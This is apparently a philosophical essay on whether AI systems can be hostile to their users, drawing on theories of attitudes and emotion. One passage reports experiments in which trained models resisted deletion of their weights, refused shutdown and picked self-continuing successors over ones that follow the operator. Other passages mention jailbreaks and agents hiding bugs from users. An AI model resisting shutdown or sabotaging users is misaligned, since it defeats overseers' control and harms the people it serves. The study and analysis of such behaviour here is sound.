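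There is some evidence against the shoggoth, the idea that a creature with plans of its own lies behind the character. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it produced lines of file data, as if the request had come from a programming notebook. Another result makes it harder to separate the character from the rest of the model. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that promised a probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model completed it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the model before post-training had typically given the two outcomes nearly equal odds. The preference for pleasant tasks had affected the user's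 words, not just the Assistant's, and a dislike of users might spread in the same way. Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle the matter.

Beckmann and Butlin offer two ways to count minds. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one character is active, so a conversation that shifts from the Assistant to another character contains two minds. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in a running model that produces a given character, so each appearance of that character is the same mind. The case of Phineas Gage counts against the instance-persona view. Gage, a railroad worker, changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain, but people still regard him as one man. Like Gage, the later character in a conversation keeps access to what happened before the change. Keeling and Street would say that whether a changed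 character is still the same one depends on how it changed. A character that drifts slowly can remain the same, as a child does while growing up, whereas a sudden "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to drop its trained behaviour) may replace it with a new one.

### When a model says "I"

If a chatbot is asked who holds its attitudes and answers "I do", "I" could refer to the weights, the character or the conversation. *The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that an AI system can coherently draw the boundary of its identity in several ways, including around the instance, the model or the persona. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, found that training can determine which such option a model adopts, with large effects.

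Hao and Ho took five open models and trained five versions of each. They trained each version on 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues to identify as one thing: its weights, its current running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues explained what "I" meant and when that thing would end. Hao and Ho filtered out anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgment, so the training data included no instructions for a model to protect itself.

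The models then responded to scenarios by choosing from fixed options. In one, a maintainer proposes to end a single attribute, for example by deleting every copy of the current weights, without affecting how well the work gets done. In another, the model is told about an identical deployment elsewhere and has to say whether that deployment is itself. In a third, the maintainer wants to shut the model down and hand its work to the identical copy. The results are averages over the five models, usually with 64 answers from each version to each scenario.

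| What "I" referred to | Change in how often it rejected ending that thing | Said the copy was itself | Accepted replacement by the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights | +45 points | 70% | 74% |
| Its running process | +52 points | 0% | 11% |
| Its model family | +27 points | 39% | 74% |
| Its goal | +8 points | 80% | 95% |
| Its preferences | +24 points | 83% | 84% |
| Original models, for comparison | none | under 1% | 47% |

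Of the 20 changes in how the models treated attributes they had not learned to identify with, 14 were toward accepting the loss of the attribute. Models that identified with their weights often refused to let a maintainer delete those weights, but most of their answers accepted a shutdown when the same weights would survive elsewhere. They accepted shutdown only 18% of the time when the replacement was an unrelated system.

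In another scenario, a model sets up its own successor. In 96% of cases, the original models chose a successor that follows the operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in 41% to 46% of cases, and they often made the successor a continuation of themselves.

All of these are choices in imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so it's uncertain how well the effects would carry over to agents doing real work. Still, a few thousand sentences changed what the models treated as themselves. So a model that says "I resent my users" may be repeating a definition of "I" that it learned in training, which is poor evidence about what holds the resentment. The experiments also show how a tester could see hostility where there is none. The results suggest that many models that reject a maintainer's plan to delete their weights would stop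 objecting if a copy survived, which probably wouldn't satisfy someone who hated the maintainer.

### Thirty hostile conversations

Suppose that one set of weights produces 1,000 conversations, and that 30 of them contain behaviour that would count as hostile. The numbers are invented, and so are these details:

- Ten machines share the work, and each handles parts of both friendly and hostile conversations.
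- In all 30 hostile conversations, the same spiteful character replaces the usual Assistant. It is there from the start in 20 of them and appears suddenly, partway through, in the other 10.
- The conversations come from 250 customers with four each, and the system keeps separate notes on every customer. Three customers meet hostility in all four of their conversations, and 18 others meet it once.

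| What holds the attitude | Hostile subjects | Is any of them stably hostile? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 at most | Not toward users in general, since 970 conversations were friendly |
| Hardware instances | 10 at most | No, since every machine also produced friendly conversations |
| Threads (Chalmers) | 30 | 20 were hostile throughout, but only for one conversation |
| A separate character in each conversation (Keeling and Street, or the instance-persona view) | 30 | All 30, but only for as long as each lasted |
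| One character that recurs (the model-persona view) | 1 | Yes, the spiteful character was hostile every time |
| Agents with stored memory | 21 | 3 were hostile in every conversation |
| Nothing that lasts (Birch) | 0 | No |

The table might understate how hostile the weights are. Suppose that all 30 hostile conversations began with an insult from the customer and none of the others did. Then the weights would have a completely reliable tendency to produce hostility toward customers who open with an insult, and the 3% would reflect how rare such customers are.

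If a tester identifies the spiteful character by its spite, finding it hostile every time is not evidence that its hostility is stable, because a friendly response would not have been counted as that character's. The result is evidence only if the tester can identify the character in another way, perhaps by its style or by the model's internal activity, and then finds it hostile each time.

The three customers who met hostility every time are the best sign of a lasting attitude toward particular people. If each conversation had an independent 3% chance of being hostile, a given customer's chance of four hostile conversations in a row would be 0.03⁴, or less than one in a million, and the chance of it happening to any of 250 customers would be about 1 in 5,000. Something must be carrying over from one conversation to the next. It could be the notes or the customers' own behavior, since they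 may start every conversation by swearing at the chatbot.

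## What a system must have or do to hold an attitude

Something carried over between the conversations of the three customers who met hostility every time, but it may not have been an attitude. A "no refunds" sign can lead a shop to turn the same customer away every week, but the sign has no attitude toward her. Philosophers disagree about what else an attitude requires. Some identify it with a pattern of tendencies, and others with a stored internal state. A third group thinks that a system has whatever attitudes best explain its conduct. Sceptics doubt that language models have any attitudes.

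### Tendencies to act, think and feel

In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2012) argues that having an attitude is mainly a matter of matching a stereotype, a cluster of tendencies that ordinary people would consider typical of that attitude. People who love baseball, for example, enjoy watching games, make time for them, talk about them with other fans and care who wins. On his view, these tendencies are enough for them to count as loving baseball, whatever is stored in their heads. Schwitzgebel intends this account to cover hating and resenting as well as believing and wanting.

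The tendencies only have to hold when other things are equal. Someone who respects her colleagues may still dismiss what they say when she is in a foul mood. Schwitzgebel doesn't write out a stereotype for hostility toward a person, but one might look like this:

| Someone hostile to a person tends to | Kind of tendency | Could a language model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm or obstruct them with nothing else to gain | Acting | Yes, for example by keeping quiet about a bug |
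| Disparage them, to their face or to others | Acting | Yes |
| Give them less help than other people get | Acting | Yes, for example through careless answers |
| Take the worst view of anything ambiguous they do | Thinking | Yes, for example by treating a repeated question as an attempt to cheat |
| Discount evidence in their favour | Thinking | Yes, if an apology makes no difference to later replies |
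| Remember their offences | Thinking | Within one conversation, and beyond it with stored memory |
| Brood about them when they are absent | Thinking | Not an ordinary chatbot, which does nothing between messages, but possibly an agent that runs all day |
| Admit, at least in private, to disliking them | Speaking | Yes, though the words come cheap |
| Enjoy their failures and resent their successes | Feeling | It could write as if it did, but whether it would feel anything is unknown |
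| Grow tense or angry when they appear | Feeling | Also unknown |

A language model could therefore have all the listed tendencies to act and most of the listed tendencies to think. Whether it could be hostile without the last two items depends on whether hostility must involve emotion.

To hold an attitude, a system needs more than the capacity to act on it. Schwitzgebel points out that people can have the capacity to do something without any tendency to do it. Nearly every language model can write an insult when a user asks for one, but that doesn't show how it treats people who don't ask. A model that turns abusive only after an elaborate jailbreak shows a capacity for abuse rather than a tendency toward it, like a vase that would break if someone dropped it.

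It can also be hard to tell which tendency produced a given reply. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that different sets of dispositions could produce the same sample of outputs.

When someone has a sincere-seeming thought but almost none of the tendencies that should go with it, Schwitzgebel calls it a "wraith" of the attitude and compares it to singing "I'm headed to Graceland" to oneself. A chatbot that types "I hate you" and then carefully debugs the user's program has at most a wraith of hatred. An agent that says it is always happy to help but regularly hides bugs from the people it works for matches the stereotype of hostility better than that of goodwill. Schwitzgebel thinks how people live usually matters more to those around them than what they profess.

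### With or without feeling

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes two versions of the view that attitudes are dispositions. Narrow dispositionalism counts only tendencies to act and to enter other mental states. Wide dispositionalism also counts tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as a pang of disappointment. Schwitzgebel's version is wide. A model that met every item in the table except the two feelings would be hostile on a narrow account but a borderline case on a wide one.

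Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that there is good reason to accept the wide version. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. That seems right for beliefs and desires but is less clear for hostility, since someone might reasonably say that the aliens were working against us and still think it too early to say they hated us.

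Schwitzgebel's own account leaves some room for calling a machine hostile without considering whether it has feelings. When people say that a dog believes there is a bone by the tree, they ignore the part of the stereotype of belief that involves talking, and this misleads nobody because everyone knows that dogs can't talk. Speakers could likewise ignore the feelings in the stereotype of hostility. But people disagree about whether chatbots feel anything, so some listeners would be misled unless the speaker said that feelings had been left out.

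### Systems that are half hostile

One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Alfred, a manager who owes his career partly to an older colleague, Bertie. Alfred tells his wife that he is grateful, and sometimes he feels it. He would react gratefully if Bertie turned up looking rumpled and insecure, but ungratefully if Bertie looked sleek and confident. Schwitzgebel says Alfred is "kind of" grateful, and he thinks there is nothing left to find out once someone has described Alfred's tendencies. A chatbot that was patient with nervous beginners but scornful of confident experts would be "kind of" hostile to its users in the same way.

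The philosopher Edouard Machery likens attitudes to character traits. According to Lee's *A Dispositional Account of Aversive Racism*, Machery thinks an attitude is a broad disposition to behave and think toward an object in a way that reflects some preference, and that this disposition depends on various mental states. A person's courage, for example, depends on her moral beliefs, fear reactions, pride and self-control, none of which is courage by itself. If hostility works like this, a model could be hostile to users without containing any single state that counts as hostility. A habit of reading requests suspiciously, a low estimate of users' competence and a weak inclination to check its own work might together be enough.

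Machery denies that people have ambivalent attitudes, except perhaps in pathological cases. He argues that if someone favours a thing in some contexts and opposes it in others, ascribing an attitude to them doesn't help predict their behaviour overall. Schwitzgebel also rejects the idea of contradictory attitudes, and would describe such a person's particular tendencies instead.

Lee thinks that averaging responses throws away information. Suppose that raters score how two chatbots treat their users, from −5 for cruel to +5 for kind. One chatbot scores 0 in every conversation, while the other scores +4 in half of its conversations and −4 in the rest. Both average 0, though they treat users very differently. Lee proposes describing an attitude by the whole distribution of responses, a method borrowed from research on personality. If the second chatbot's scores were spread in the same way month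 after month, it would have a stable but ambivalent attitude.

That would be useful to a company, which could expect half of its customers to have a bad experience, but less useful to Ana, who wants to know whether she will be one of them. If the low scores all went to people who had complained, "hostile to customers who complain" would be a better description than "ambivalent about customers". Machery would have no reason to object to it, because it describes a single preference about a narrower group.

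### A stored state with the right role

Representationalists think that holding an attitude means having an internal state with a certain content and role. Someone who believes that it is raining has a state that represents rain and plays the part of a belief, for example by leading them to take an umbrella. Grzankowski's account of hatred is representationalist because it requires a representation of the hated person. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's three conditions for beliefs and desires. The states must have content that can be evaluated (as true or false, for instance), they must cause things, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them.

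A system that keeps notes may be the easiest case for a representationalist. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents in Smallville, a simulated town that researchers built in 2023. Software around a language model saved each agent's observations and plans as English sentences and fed the important ones back to the model. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited residents around the town, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in such an agent's files meet Fodor's conditions, because they have content, they affect what the agent does and their effects make sense. By this reasoning, a note at the phone company that read "make sure Ana never gets her money back" could be part of a real desire to thwart her.

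The content of a note doesn't determine which attitude it belongs to. The note "Ana complains a lot" might lead one chatbot to obstruct her and another to take extra care over her bill. Representationalists distinguish attitudes by the role a representation plays, so the same thought can be a belief in one person and a hope in another. On this view, the note would count toward hostility only if the system used it roughly as a hostile person would.

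A system without notes would have to hold a standing attitude in its weights. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have internal representations of the world. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, they discuss Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers used probes, simple programs that read information from a model's internal activity, to work out whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Editing that activity can test whether the model uses the information. Hostility is very different from a board position, but a representationalist would want this sort of evidence about it.

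### What representationalists say against tendencies

Representationalists think that dispositions leave too much unexplained. A glass doesn't break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it. Likewise, a tendency to insult people needs a mental event to trigger it, and if that event is the activation of a representation, the representation seems to explain the insult.

Representationalists also point to experiments. In 1956, Jerome Bruner and colleagues reported that people sort cards faster, and with fewer mistakes, when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. The correct pile is the same, but a representationalist can say that the second instruction has a more complicated form in the mind, with two negations to process. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a dull task and then paid them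 to tell others that it was fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, whereas people who had lied for $1 felt uncomfortable and came to believe what they had said. It is hard to see how a list of the tendencies typical of a belief would have predicted this.

Representationalists can also explain cases like Alfred's, because a mind may keep conflicting attitudes in separate stores. Alfred could have a grateful thought in one store and a resentful one in another, and Bertie's appearance could determine which he retrieves.

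Schwitzgebel's paper offers material for a reply. On causes, he would consider identifying each person's attitude with whatever physical state underlies their tendencies at the time. If a vase's fragility can cause it to break, hostility can cause an insult in the same sense. On the experiments, a dispositionalist can separate what an attitude is from what explains it. A mechanic may trace a car's unreliability to its wiring, but unreliability isn't a kind of wiring, and another car may be unreliable because of its fuel pump. According to Lee, many psychologists similarly treat attitudes as dispositions and then look for the mental states and processes behind them.

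Schwitzgebel also imagines aliens from Beta Hydri who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, plan how to get more molybdenum, and feel pleasure when they succeed. He thinks people would rightly say that the aliens value molybdenum over gold, whatever is inside their heads. He then imagines a brain scanner that finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in a woman named Andi, who nevertheless guesses that newborn giraffes are no more than three feet tall and is surprised to hear otherwise. He thinks she doesn't believe the sentence. By analogy, a model that somehow stored "users are contemptible", but treated users well in every situation that could arise, would not be hostile.

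A representationalist can accept the verdict on Andi, because a sentence that has no effect on what she says or does isn't functioning as a belief. The alien case is harder for a representationalist to accommodate. It is also more relevant to AI systems, which may well behave in familiar ways through unfamiliar mechanisms.

Testers cannot try every situation, so a model that has behaved well in a thousand tests may still have a tendency that none of them brought out. A stored state might reveal that tendency, so even a dispositionalist has a reason to look for one inside the model.

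Shevlin (2026) argues in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that how closely a system's inner workings must resemble a human mind's depends on what one wants the concept of belief for. Shevlin notes that the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum build several features of human psychology into their account of belief. For example, evidence against a belief makes its holder uncomfortable, and a belief grows stronger over time if left alone. Language models would probably fail such a test. But a definition can be too narrow. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different types of cell, so a biologist who defined vision by the vertebrate type would have to conclude that insects can't see. Similarly, someone studying human hatred may want a definition that includes human quirks, but a broader one is needed to judge whether an agent will sabotage its users.

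### The best explanation of what it does

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett tie having attitudes to how well those attitudes explain behaviour. In Dennett's version, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. Chalmers's definition of quasi-belief relies on a similar test. On this view, Ana's chatbot is hostile only if treating it as hostile predicts its behaviour better than treating it as careless or as following a policy of avoiding refunds.

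Goldstein and Levinstein argue that beliefs and desires require robust dispositions to act as well as internal representations. They think the case for language models is weakest on dispositions, where they find the evidence suggestive but inconclusive.

One objection to the view that language models hold attitudes is that they can only produce text. One reply is that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires, and another is that some models already control robots. A third is based on research on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more as the proposer if it had already played the other role, which looks like the beginning of strategy.

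Goldstein and Levinstein take instability more seriously. A slight change in a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent, much as Chalmers thinks, so the agent that plays chess on Tuesday has no interest in the poetry Monday's agent was writing. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that explains its varied behaviour, and it doesn't always say what it believes.

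Neither reply gives much support to the claim that a model is hostile to its users in general. If each session is a separate agent, a hostile agent lasts only until its session ends. If the model's underlying goal is to please, it may insult one user and flatter another because that is what each seems to want, in which case the insult isn't hostile. The appeal to a hidden goal also needs to come with a prediction, because otherwise anyone could explain away a model's kindness by saying that it was lying.

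Newer evidence suggests that instability is less of a problem for the best models, at least where beliefs are concerned. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could stand for what a model believes about a case. In one of their three settings, a model read about a patient and answered 16 differently worded prompts. Some asked for the probability that the patient had chronic kidney disease, some asked whether to order a test, and some offered bets. Smolin and Wilder assumed that the model had a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and that for a yes-or-no decision

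log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

where a and b depend on the question but not on the patient. To illustrate, suppose that a is 0, b is 2 and z is 0.8. The odds of z are 4 to 1, so the odds of "yes" are 4² to 1, or 16 to 1, and the model should say "yes" about 94% of the time.

Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others, with 500 cases in each setting. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. With the strongest models, the method also worked for types of question and subject matter it had not been fitted to.

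Testers could check for hostility in a similar way, by estimating how well disposed a model is to a user from some of its choices, such as how it reviews the user's code, and then predicting others, such as whether it mentions a security hole. "Hostile" would be a useful description if one such estimate predicted the model's tone, effort and honesty, but not if the three varied independently, however nasty the tone. Smolin and Wilder's results don't show whether one estimate would predict all three, because a model can have a coherent view about a patient's kidneys without having any view about the person asking.

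### Attempts to explain the attitude away

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two kinds of argument against ascribing minds to language models. One, the "robustness strategy", cites uneven performance as evidence. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect cheating or memorised answers. Sceptics have a similar suspicion about a model whose apparent ability disappears when the wording changes.

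Grzankowski and colleagues answer that failures can have other causes. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks rather than letters. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. Similarly, a hostile employee may be charming while the manager is in the room, and a hostile model may reply politely because its system prompt requires it, so a single friendly answer doesn't refute a claim of hostility. But each such explanation needs its own evidence, such as ruder replies when the prompt is removed. Otherwise, no amount of friendliness could count against the claim.

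The "etiological strategy" appeals to where the behaviour came from. In one form, the sceptic says that the model writes insults only because it learned to predict text that contained plenty of them, so there is no need to attribute an attitude to it. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, this works only if the sceptic's explanation competes with one that cites the attitude and is the better of the two. Often the two are compatible. A childhood among bigots may explain how a man came to hate his neighbours without showing that he doesn't hate them. The sceptic's explanation isn't clearly better either. "It predicts the next token" fits anything a model might write, so it can't be used to predict which users the model will treat badly, whereas attributing hostility to the model does at least yield a prediction.

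The other form of the strategy would rule out attitudes altogether, for instance on the grounds that a mind needs a body or a history of sharing thoughts with others. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such requirements are disputed, and that it is hard to prove that training never gives a model what it supposedly lacks.

The argument from training is stronger against models' self-reports. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that learning from human descriptions of experience plausibly explains why a model produces reports of experience, whether or not it has any. Shevlin adds that these self-reports can be badly wrong. When Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its offices, it generated a statement that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This is another reason, besides Hao and Ho's results, to distrust a chatbot's statement that it resents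 its users.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a view they call modest inflationism. They treat people's habit of ascribing minds to chatbots as some evidence that chatbots have minds, though further findings could overturn it. Beliefs and desires are fairly undemanding states, since some plausible accounts of them don't require consciousness. If a model meets the conditions of such an account, speakers can legitimately say that it has beliefs or desires, provided they make clear that they mean the terms in that sense. Conscious experience is far more demanding, and Grzankowski and colleagues urge much more caution about ascribing it. They argue that the undemanding account, even if incomplete as a theory of human belief, picks out a simpler kind of state that is real and mental, so the claim that a model has beliefs is not merely true by definition.

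What a system needs in order to be hostile depends on what "hostility" means. If it means a tendency to work against users as an end in itself, the system seems to need only something like beliefs about who they are and a desire that they do badly. Bitterness would require more. There could therefore be good evidence that a model tends to work against its users, while the claim that it hates them remained a guess.

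### Whether people store their attitudes

Requiring more stability of a machine than of people would be unfair, and psychologists disagree about how stable human attitudes are. Russell Fazio treats an attitude as a link in memory between an object and an evaluation of it. If the link is strong, the evaluation comes to mind as soon as the person encounters the object. Norbert Schwarz argues that people construct their evaluations when they need them, from whatever is in mind at the time. Albarracin and colleagues count both stored and newly constructed evaluations as attitudes.

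Suppose Ben has disliked his neighbour for years. He may have a stored evaluation of her that he retrieves whenever he sees her. In that case, if he gives a milder answer about her one day, the link between her and the evaluation may be weak, or the question may be a poor measure. Alternatively, he may form the evaluation anew each morning and reach the same verdict because he hears the same barking dog and recalls the same quarrel about the fence. If he then met her on holiday, away from the dog and the fence, he might find her quite pleasant. While he stayed at home, his dislike could look equally steady in both cases.

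If human attitudes are stored, a critic can reasonably expect a machine's hostility to persist when its situation changes. If people instead construct them on the spot, a model that reaches the same hostile judgment whenever it has the same information in its context window is doing roughly what Ben does. But Ben keeps his memories when he goes on holiday, whereas a chatbot can lose everything it knew about Ana between conversations. People almost never lose that much, so their steadiness from day to day is a poor standard for a chatbot that starts afresh each time.

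Rewording is a fairer comparison, because people and models can both answer the same question in two forms. Smolin and Wilder point out that the beliefs people express also vary with how they are asked, and therefore treat any single answer as a noisy sign of what a model believes. A tester could give people and a model the same rewordings, and count the model as unstable only if its answers varied more than people's.

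If attitudes are constructed, a claim about the chatbot's hostility should include the information it constructs that attitude from, for example "it is hostile to Ana whenever it can see her record of complaints". Friendly service on a day when the record failed to load would then not be evidence against the claim. It would still be no easier to show that the hostility is stable.

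## Whether hostility requires emotion

Suppose a model did regularly work against its users, with nothing else to gain. Some people would still refuse to call it hostile, because they think that hostility involves feeling and that software has no feelings. Written out, their argument is:

1. Hostility is a sentiment, as love and hatred are.
2. A sentiment is a disposition to feel emotions toward a particular object.
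3. Today's AI systems feel nothing.
4. So today's AI systems are not hostile.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. In Grzankowski's example, Adam was disposed to fear snakes before he had ever met one. A system that has felt nothing so far might likewise be disposed to feel anger at its users. For the argument to work, premise 3 has to mean that these systems would feel nothing under any circumstances. That is harder to establish, since there is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything. But someone who grants the premise can still reject the argument by showing that hostility doesn't depend on feeling.

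### Sentiments and the emotions they lead to

The philosopher C. D. Broad distinguished emotions from sentiments in 1954. Emotions are episodes, whereas a sentiment is a standing disposition that forms after someone repeatedly feels emotions toward an object. The sentiment keeps some of the character of those emotions, so a hatred that began in fear may remain fearful. *Emotional Dispositions*, a passage from an early psychology textbook, gives the example of a cat with a permanent tendency to get angry when it sees a certain child nearby.

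Sentiments are easy to confuse with moods and character traits. Rosas Morales (2011), in *La estructura disposicional de los sentimientos*, describes four ways a man called Juan might be sad. If he is sad because his cat has died, that is an emotion. If he wakes up sad without knowing why, that is a mood, and if he is simply a sad man, that is a trait. If he is still sad about his divorce five years later, in the sense that he becomes sad whenever he finds an old letter from his ex-wife, that is a sentiment, because it lasts and has a definite object. A chatbot that was sour with everyone about everything would be closer to having a trait than a sentiment, so premise 1 would not apply to it.

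On the standard view, sentiments last longer than emotions. Some psychologists add that a sentiment is only a tendency to have certain emotions. Vendrell Ferran (2022), in *Emotions and Sentiments*, quotes Royzman, McCauley and Rozin, who describe hatred as "a tendency to emote in a number of ways". If Ben hates his neighbour, he may be angry when her dog barks, pleased when her roof leaks and anxious when she stands for the residents' committee. On this view, his hatred is the tendency to have all of these emotions, depending on what happens to her, rather than any one of them.

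Premise 2 relies on this view. If it is right, and if emotions have to be felt, a system without feelings cannot hate.

Premise 1 is open to doubt for a simpler reason, because people use "hostility" for different things. In Buss's cognitive sense, for instance, a person could be hostile just by believing that others are out to get him. Jon Elster and Hilge Landweer, among others, count hatred as an emotion in its own right rather than a sentiment, and the psychologist Eran Halperin thinks it comes in two forms, a "burning" emotion and a chronic sentiment. If hatred is an emotion, the argument against machine hatred becomes shorter, since it needs only the premises that emotions have to be felt and that the system feels nothing.

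### Vendrell Ferran's account of hate

Vendrell Ferran agrees that hate is a sentiment but denies that its duration makes it one. Her main counterexample is "existential envy", which can mark a relationship between siblings for life, as in the story of Cain and Abel. A woman who envies her sister in this way tends to belittle her, get angry when she succeeds and think she doesn't deserve other people's admiration. Such envy may last for decades, yet envy is normally counted as an emotion.

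A defender of the standard view could say that "envy" is ambiguous, and that a pang of envy and a lifetime of it are different kinds of state. Vendrell Ferran replies that they have too much in common to be different kinds. Both are directed at a rival who has something the envier wants and sees as good, and both hurt in the same way when they surface. Halperin offers another defence, that the same state counts as an emotion when it is short and as a sentiment when it is long. Vendrell Ferran thinks the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that some lasting states occasionally flare up.

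She also rejects the idea that sentiments differ from emotions because they build up slowly. Fear can build up too, over a series of bad encounters, and some hatred seems to arise at once, as when a man who grew up among xenophobes hates a foreigner he has just met. According to Vendrell Ferran, he inherited his hatred from the people around him. If hatred can be inherited this way, a chatbot's lack of past dealings with Ana doesn't rule out hostility toward her. It might have picked up a low opinion of a group she belongs to from its training text.

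On her account, an emotion responds to some feature of its object, as fear responds to danger, while a sentiment shapes how someone sees the whole object. To hate someone is to regard them as thoroughly evil and to look for faults that confirm it. The hatred need not begin with a fault, since people sometimes hate others for being cleverer or more successful than they are. Hate doesn't always feel bad, because looking down on the target can be a pleasure.

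Her account also sorts hatred into four types, based on whether another person could take the target's place and whether the hater can trace the hatred to something the target really did or threatened.

| | Anyone of the kind will do | Only this person will do |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable to a real wrong or threat | Tom hates liars because they destroy trust | Tom hates John for attacking and injuring him |
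| Not traceable to one | Tom hates foreigners for "endangering" his country's ethnic make-up | Tom hates Max for being a better philosopher |

A chatbot's inherited hostility would belong in the bottom left corner. The right-hand column would require it to recognise someone.

If Vendrell Ferran is right that hate is more than a tendency to feel other things, premise 2 is false as it stands. But a sceptic could easily revise it, because Vendrell Ferran also holds that there is something it is like to hate, as there is to be ashamed. The sceptic can then say that a sentiment is a way of regarding someone that its subject sometimes feels, so a system that could never feel anything still could not have one.

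Vendrell Ferran's account leaves more behind when the feelings are taken away, because it includes a slanted way of looking at a person, which testers could look for. They might give a coding agent the record of ten jobs Ana did, nine of them done well, and let it choose which files to open before it writes her a reference. If it kept opening files until it found the bad job, but stopped earlier with other people's records, it would be doing something that Vendrell Ferran considers typical of hate.

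### What each theory of emotion implies

Premise 2 is about *feeling* emotions, and some theorists think that one can have an emotion without feeling it. According to Deonna, Tappolet and Teroni, in *Emotion, Philosophical Issues about*, the vast majority of philosophers accept that people can have an emotion without noticing it, as when someone in danger attends to the danger and not to their fear. A more radical claim is that someone can have an emotion and feel nothing at all, and only this claim would allow a machine that feels nothing to have emotions. Far fewer philosophers accept it, though some psychologists find it useful to separate having an emotion from feeling it, because behaviour or brain activity can indicate an emotion when there is no sign that the person feels one.

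Whether hostility requires emotion depends on what an emotion is. A hiker who meets a grizzly bear judges that it is dangerous, has a racing heart and an unpleasant feeling, stares at the bear, and gets ready to run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of emotion by which of these parts they treat as essential.

William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes as they happen, so we are afraid because we tremble. A chatbot has no body, and if it feels nothing, it has no emotions on any theory that equates emotions with feelings. One well-known problem with James's theory is that we can give reasons for being angry, such as the other person's sneering tone, but not for the way chocolate tastes, so anger seems to be more than a sensation. John Dewey also objected that if we are angry because we strike, anger cannot be what makes us strike. His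 objection is particularly relevant to machines, since the main reason to worry about a hostile one is what its hostility would make it do.

Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum hold that emotions are judgements of value. On a simple version of this view, being angry with someone is judging that they have wronged you. A system without feelings could then be angry if it can judge how others have treated it. But this judgement isn't enough for anger, since a woman can judge that her brother wronged her in 1995 and no longer be angry about it. Emotions can also occur without the matching judgement, as when some people who judge that flying is safe are still afraid of it.

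Defenders of the theory that emotions are judgements have responded by broadening what counts as a judgement to include a desire to act, or even what Nussbaum calls the "disorderly motions" of emotion. The encyclopedia calls this a pyrrhic victory, since a broad enough notion of judgement makes the theory trivially true. Others openly say that emotions involve more than judgement. A machine might still qualify as angry if anger is a judgement plus a desire to retaliate, but not if anger also requires a feeling, as William Lyons proposed.

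**Perceptions of value.** Many philosophers conclude that emotions are more like perceptions than judgements, because someone standing on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon may see the drop as dangerous while knowing that it isn't. The implications for machines depend on the version of this view. Jesse Prinz held that emotions are literally perceptions of changes in one's own body, so a chatbot, which has no body, can't have them. Christine Tappolet holds that they are perceptual experiences of qualities such as danger or insult, so a system with no experiences can't have them either. Robert Roberts describes an emotion as an impression based on something one cares about, as when a father sees a fire as a danger to his daughter. A model with goals might represent a user as a threat to them, but asking whether that representation is an "impression" raises the original question of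 whether the model feels anything.

This theory would lead one to look for mismatches between a model's stated judgement and its behaviour. For example, a model might correctly state that Ana's last message was polite but keep treating it as an attack, like the visitor who knows the platform is safe but backs away from the edge. That would be some evidence of a state separate from the model's stated judgement, although a badly designed program could behave the same way.

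Andrea Scarantino's motivational theory defines an emotion by what it does. Anger makes a range of actions more likely, all aimed at attacking someone who has given offence. It also takes priority by interrupting other activities, crowding out information irrelevant to that goal and preparing the body to act. Feelings may result, but they aren't necessary. Of the main theories of emotion, this is the most favourable to machine emotion. If an insult made a coding agent more likely to delete the user's files, sneer at her and delay her work, and if these aims displaced its assigned task, the agent would have much of what Scarantino requires. Researchers have looked for states roughly like this in language models, under the name "functional emotions".

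A chatbot still has nothing that obviously corresponds to preparing the body. It may also lack the function that, for Scarantino, makes anger *about* slights, which is to cause aggression in response to them. Evolution and learning could have given anger that function in people. In a model, an aggressive reaction might have the function of answering a slight, or it might be a by-product of learning to continue human quarrels, and it isn't obvious how to tell which. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni also tie emotions to action, but they think an emotion is the *experience* of one's body being ready to act. On their version, a system without feelings can't have emotions.

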